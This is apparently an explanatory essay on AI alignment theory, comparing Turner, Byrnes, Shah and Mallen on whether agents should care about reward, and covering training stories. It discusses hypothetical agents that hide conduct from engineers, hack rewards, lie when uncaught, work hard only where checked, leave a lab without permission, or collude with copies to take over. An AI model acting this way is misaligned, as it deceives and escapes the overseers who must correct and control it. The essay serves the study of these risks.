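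Engineers already rely on this control. Byrnes's *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety: The technical alignment problem* (a chapter first published in 2022 and revised in January 2026) describes their usual routine. They train an agent, watch what it does, and change the reward or the environment if they don't like the result. If a boat in a racing game collects points by spinning in circles, they can start rewarding it for passing waypoints along the course. Byrnes expects this routine to fail once an agent can plan around the engineers, because an agent that foresees the next change can hide what it is doing.

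Designers who can edit P still need to know what to write. Byrnes imagines that they have written a 700-page book on what it means for an AI to act ethically. He says nobody has any idea how to turn such a book into code that outputs a reward, so researchers look for goals that are easier to score. In one proposal, called debate, two copies of an AI argue for opposite answers to a question and the winner gets the reward. Designers then don't need to know the right answer to set up the reward.

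Controlling P gives control over the agent only if the agent is inner-aligned with P. Turner imagines a defender who hopes that achieving inner alignment would take less understanding of training than instilling a wish for diamonds. Turner sees no reason to expect that, because a wish for P's output is also a value that training would have to instil.

### Steering an agent that wants reward

If designers did produce an agent that wants reward, they could direct it by changing what earns reward. A commenter on *Reward button alignment* compares such an agent to an employee who does a boring job for the money. The employer can move the employee to a different job without first making them love the new one.

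In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris call fitness-seekers, including reward-seekers, a "more controllable" class because they seem fairly likely to keep following local incentives after training. Mallen develops the idea in Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026). When its task changes, a model made of separate habits may need retraining on each one, but a reward-seeker mainly has to update its belief about what earns reward. A few new training examples might be enough for that, or even a sentence in the prompt if developers have always been honest about rewards.

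Mallen gives other reasons to think that reward-seekers are safer than schemers. Developers can often easily give reward-seekers what they want, which makes deals possible. Each instance also tends to want reward only for its own episode. If developers set a reward-seeker to watch a copy of itself, it has no obvious reason to cover up the copy's misbehaviour and may lose reward for doing so.

Developers could give such an agent nearly everything it wants as long as it appears to cooperate, which Mallen calls satiating it. A rival would then have little to offer the agent for betraying the developers, just as an agent that already earns close to the maximum has little to gain from tampering.

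But an agent that gets nearly full reward just for cooperating has little reason to work hard. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) compares the choice to training a dog. A hungry dog works harder if obeying the trainer is the best way to get food. If the trainer can't see the dog, or if someone has spilled food nearby, hunger makes it less helpful. Alignment research that people can't closely follow is like training a dog that is out of sight.

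The same responsiveness makes reward-seekers easy for other people or AIs to recruit. Mallen writes that "this controllability cuts both ways". One ambitious instance might promise to reward the others for helping it take over. If it looked capable of succeeding, they would have reason to believe the promise, because rewarding them would take almost none of its resources. Mallen also considers incentives from parties who never contact the model. A model that expects the eventual winner of a power struggle to reward past helpers could start working for whoever it thinks will win.

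Reward-seekers also try to do well only where someone might check. Mallen worries that this would harm safety research more than capabilities research. Developers can test whether a new training method raises benchmark scores, but it is much harder to tell whether a long argument that a system is safe is sound. They could end up with research that looks impressive but has no substance.

A sufficiently capable reward-seeker might also take control to secure its reward, so Mallen concludes that fitness-seeking is "not a scalable solution" and first recommends preventing it. The argument from controllability therefore gives designers a reason to prefer a reward-seeker to a schemer, but not to a model that wants what they intended. It matters most to designers who expect to fail to produce the intended model and want the failure to be less dangerous. For them, Mallen suggests favouring reward-seekers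 that respond only to the developers' own incentives.

### Turner's case against it

Turner holds that aligning an agent exclusively with a grading procedure is unnecessary, very hard and "anti-natural". He thinks designers who want diamonds should build an AI that wants diamonds and "cut out the middleman", which here is P.

They would still use rewards in training, but only as a tool. Turner compares a reward function to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue it carves.

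If the reward is only a tool, it doesn't have to be right in every situation. Turner thinks a superintelligent AI could block further updates to its weights or set the reward itself, so rewards at that stage would hardly matter. He would focus on the rewards given in early and middle training, when people can also supervise the AI more easily.

Turner suspects that demanding good behaviour in every conceivable situation could even do harm. He imagines an AI that cares about people, whose developers search for situations in which it would leave its lab without permission. They find one in which it believes that someone outside will die before it can get permission. The AI goes to help and the developers penalise it, which makes it less inclined to help people in danger. Turner offers this as a mostly theoretical concern and doesn't reject such training outright.

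He thinks inner alignment is hard partly because of how many values he expects an agent to have. He is 80% confident that it is very hard to train an agent that, after reflecting on its values, maximises only something like the number of diamonds, the number of happy people or its reward. This is a good objection to any plan that needs an agent to care only about P, as Christiano's two-step plan does. But it applies just as much to an agent meant to care only about diamonds, and it is weaker against inner alignment with P, which allows the agent to have other, minor values.

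### Two arguments from human minds

Turner's claim that inner alignment is unnatural rests mostly on people. There are two comparisons between people and trained AIs, and they concern different processes:

| | Evolution | Learning within a lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| **What changes** | The human genome, over many generations | One person's brain, over one life |
| **What drives the change** | Reproductive success | Signals from the brain's reward circuitry |
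| **What inner alignment would look like** | People who care mainly about spreading their genes | People who care mainly about triggering their reward circuitry |
| **Closest counterpart in AI** | A search that designs a whole learning system | Reward training of a single network |

The terms "inner" and "outer" alignment come from the comparison with evolution, but Byrnes warns readers that he uses them for lifetime learning.

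Byrnes quotes a thought experiment by the writer Scott Alexander to show that understanding a designer's intention doesn't mean adopting it. Aliens land and announce that they created us and meant us to eat our children, but left out the necessary gene by mistake. They ask us to line up so that they can insert it. Even if they could prove this, we would fight them. We can likewise understand what evolution selected us for without wanting it.

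Turner considers evolution a loose analogy for training an AI, but he accepts it as proof that selection can produce minds that don't want what they were selected for. Cohen replies that evolution is slow and can't test people in situations they never meet. This is a reason not to expect the same result from every training method.

Turner thinks lifetime learning is far more relevant, because a brain is a large network that learns partly from reward. He suggests imagining that the brain appeared out of nowhere, since the origin of its reward circuitry doesn't matter here. People come to care about their families, friends and dogs, and a soldier who throws himself on a grenade gives up all future reward. In the older vocabulary, all these values are inner alignment failures.

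Turner's colleague Quintin Pope concludes that an inner alignment failure is the only process that has ever produced human values, so researchers who try to prevent such failures are ruling out the one method known to work. Pope would rather study which failures lead to which values, and then arrange for an AI to have a failure that leads to good values.

Turner estimates that this evidence counts "around a bit or so" against the inner–outer approach. One bit means that the evidence is twice as likely if the approach is wrong as if it is right. Someone who was 80% confident in the approach (odds of 4 to 1) should therefore drop to odds of 2 to 1, or about 67%.

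That is a modest change, and a much larger one is hard to justify. People have much the same reward circuitry and learn in much the same way, so when Turner writes that human experience has made the point "billions and billions of times over", those cases resemble billions of runs of one design. They are little evidence of what a different network would learn from different rewards. One design is enough to refute the claim that learning from reward always produces a wish for reward, but not to show that designers who deliberately tried to produce such a wish would fail.

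The evidence from people is also less clear than the soldier example suggests. Turner acknowledges in a footnote that reward spreads to whatever accompanies it. After he and his girlfriend played a video game about a goose, he became fond of geese, and he thinks he now finds it rewarding just to think about them. If valued things generally become rewarding to think about, it is hard to distinguish a person who pursues a friend's safety from one who pursues the rewarding thought of it. The soldier, too, might have acted on whichever thought felt best at that moment.

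Pope's conclusion is also weaker than it sounds because whatever process formed human minds would have produced human values. Its success therefore doesn't show that a similar process would give an AI human values. Turner's imagined defender objects that engineers didn't build planes with flapping wings. Turner answers that copying biology has sometimes worked. He also says that he would have counted it in favour of the approach if people had turned out to be inner-aligned, so he has to count the opposite against it. This is a good reason to give the human case some weight, but it is still only one case.

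### A flawed judge or flawed values

Turner's example of a better agent is value-child, the boy who cares about working hard and not about his mother's rating. In the comments on Turner's posts, Rohin Shah asked how the mother produced him. She might instead have produced "almost-value-child", who values challenging things that require hard work, and so would enrol in harder and harder courses and get worse and worse grades.

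Shah argues that any capable AI selects its plans strongly for something. An AI that selects them for a judge's approval may trick the judge, while one that selects them by values instilled in training may have different values from the ones its designers wanted. Shah complained that Turner had described the first danger without comparing it to the second.

One commenter replied that using a judge only adds to the difficulty. Designers have to instil the right motive either way, and with a judge they also have to close the gap between diamonds and the judge's estimate of diamonds. Shah answered that two small gaps can be better than one large one. Nobody has measured the chances involved, but suppose designers have an 80% chance of making an agent care about their judge, a 75% chance that the judge is good enough, and a 40% chance of making the agent care about diamonds directly. Using the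 judge would then succeed 60% of the time, so it would be the better choice. If the first two chances were 60% and 50%, it would succeed only 30% of the time, and the direct route would be better.

Turner tried to sum up where the two of them differed. These are his guesses at both men's views:

| Task | Agent that cares about a judge's score | Agent with directly instilled values |
|---|---|---|
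| **Getting the intended motive into the agent** | Turner: very, very hard. Shah: hard | Turner: moderate to hard. Shah: hard |
| **Making sure that this motive leads to good results** | Turner: extremely hard. Shah: very hard | Turner: hard. Shah: hard |

Shah himself called it "pretty unclear" which kind of agent people should build. He expected the tools for instilling good values to help designers build good judges too, so he thought building the judge would add almost no difficulty once designers could instil those values.

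Turner's better answer is that an error can do little harm in an agent's values but serious harm in a judge whose scores the agent tries to maximize. He imagines having a value that controls all his decisions when he sees a certain QR code and otherwise has no effect. His life would probably turn out much the same. But if a judge greatly overrates even one plan, an agent that wants high scores will search for that plan.

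Shah agreed that some imperfections are harmless. He thought an AI with his present values would probably do about as well as one with the values he would reach after ideal reflection. But he worried about errors that lead an AI to put all its intelligence into the wrong goal, just as an agent with a bad judge does. A designer who mistakes pictures of diamonds for diamonds, and rewards the AI for them, may teach it to value pictures. A designer who rewards an AI for thinking "this will make pretty, transparent rocks" may end up with an AI that fills the universe with clear quartz.

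So Turner is right that instilled values don't need to be perfect, but only some imperfections are safe. A value that occasionally lapses or has an odd exception may do little harm, but one aimed at the wrong thing could be as bad as a judge that can be fooled. Designers would also have a harder time finding the mistake, because they can test a judge separately but have to infer an agent's values from its behaviour or internal activity.

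A judge also spares designers from having to decide everything in advance. If they aren't sure whether they prefer diamonds or sapphires, the judge can give the highest score to a plan that helps them find out. An agent that simply wants diamonds has no such reason to wait for their decision. Another commenter pointed out that designers can instil a goal directly without defining it precisely, as when people teach a simulated robot to do a backflip by rating its attempts. But the commenter agreed that an agent tied to a judge is easier to redirect after training.

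The disagreement may matter less to daily research than it seems. Shah expected most near-future AI systems to have direct goals even if developers trained them with elaborate judges. He would still work on debate and on reading networks' internal activity, because both could help developers notice a goal going wrong. Turner agreed that such training would produce direct goals, but he thought this was a reason to spend less time making judges impossible to fool and more time finding out how rewards shape values.

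### Byrnes's dilemma

More inner alignment can also make an agent behave worse. Byrnes calls an agent inner-aligned if its learned value function rates each plan by the reward the plan would bring. Suppose honest work brings a reward of 1 and hacking the reward system would bring a million. A value function that predicts reward perfectly rates hacking a million times as highly as honest work, so the agent hacks. If the value function gives hacking a low rating instead, the agent behaves well but is inner-misaligned by definition, because the rating underestimates the reward.

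The dilemma can arise even without hacking. Byrnes notes that a penalty for lying is easily confused with a penalty for getting caught. Suppose honesty earns a reward of 0, an unnoticed lie earns 1, a caught lie earns −3, and the developers catch 60% of lies. A crude value function that treats all lies alike assigns each one the average, 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4, so the agent never lies. As the value function becomes more accurate, it learns to distinguish the 40% of lies that nobody will notice, and the agent starts telling them.

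Byrnes avoids the dilemma by not treating inner alignment as the goal. He judges an update to the value function by whether it brings the agent's estimates closer to what the designers intend. By that standard, an update that makes the agent like the idea of hacking its reward is bad, even though it improves the agent's predictions.

How much of the dilemma remains depends on what P outputs. If the agent judges future outcomes by its present reward function, as in Everitt and colleagues' design, accurate prediction needn't give it a reason to rewrite that function. But the problem with lies remains if the function rewards every lie it fails to recognise. Designers who want to stop short of perfect prediction also need a way to block the updates they don't want. They can't use the reward for this, because those updates make the agent better at predicting the reward. Byrnes hopes for methods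 that connect the designers' intentions to the agent's goals more directly, such as tools that read its thoughts and influence its reward, but he doesn't claim to know how to build them.

### Training stories

Hubinger later proposed describing alignment plans as training stories, which don't assume the agent should care about its reward. A training story, as Turner's essay quotes him, has two parts. The training goal is a mechanistic description of the model the designers hope to get. The training rationale explains why training would produce that model and not another.

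The older approach is one kind of training story, whose goal is a model that optimises for the loss or reward function it was trained on. Hubinger acknowledges that the terms "inner" and "outer" alignment presume that this is the right way to build an aligned model, which he says was probably "our biggest mistake in formulating that terminology".

For the maze robot, designers could now aim for a robot that wants gold coins and has no interest in the button. They might argue that wanting gold coins will be the simplest motive that earns the reward, because they will put the coins in random places, add silver coins that earn nothing, and keep the button out of sight. Each part of that argument could be wrong, and they could test some of it by changing the mazes. They would not have to show that the watcher at the glass cannot be fooled.

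This changes which plans look hopeless. Turner considers rewarding an AI whenever it makes its trainer smile. An AI that tried to maximise smiles would be a disaster, because it could force people to smile. In a training story, we have to ask what values those rewards would build in the network. Turner says the answer isn't clear, and he doesn't claim that the plan would work.

One reader of Turner's essay accepted his account of what rewards do but thought it made alignment harder, because designers have even less control than they had supposed if a reward function doesn't determine what an agent wants. Turner concedes that a precise theory of how training shapes values probably won't arrive in time. In 2022 he wrote that he would become more pessimistic if his approach didn't produce new, experimentally confirmed insights within about a year. Azarbal's 2025 experiment, which grew out of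 one of Turner's ideas, confirmed that training can strengthen a habit it never rewards, but this is still far from being able to choose a value and reliably instill it.

By comparison, Byrnes gives a fairly complete explanation of why training would make an agent want its reward button pressed. That goal becomes dangerous, however, once the agent can seize the button. Caring about people would be a much better goal, but nobody has yet given a comparably detailed reason to expect training to produce it.
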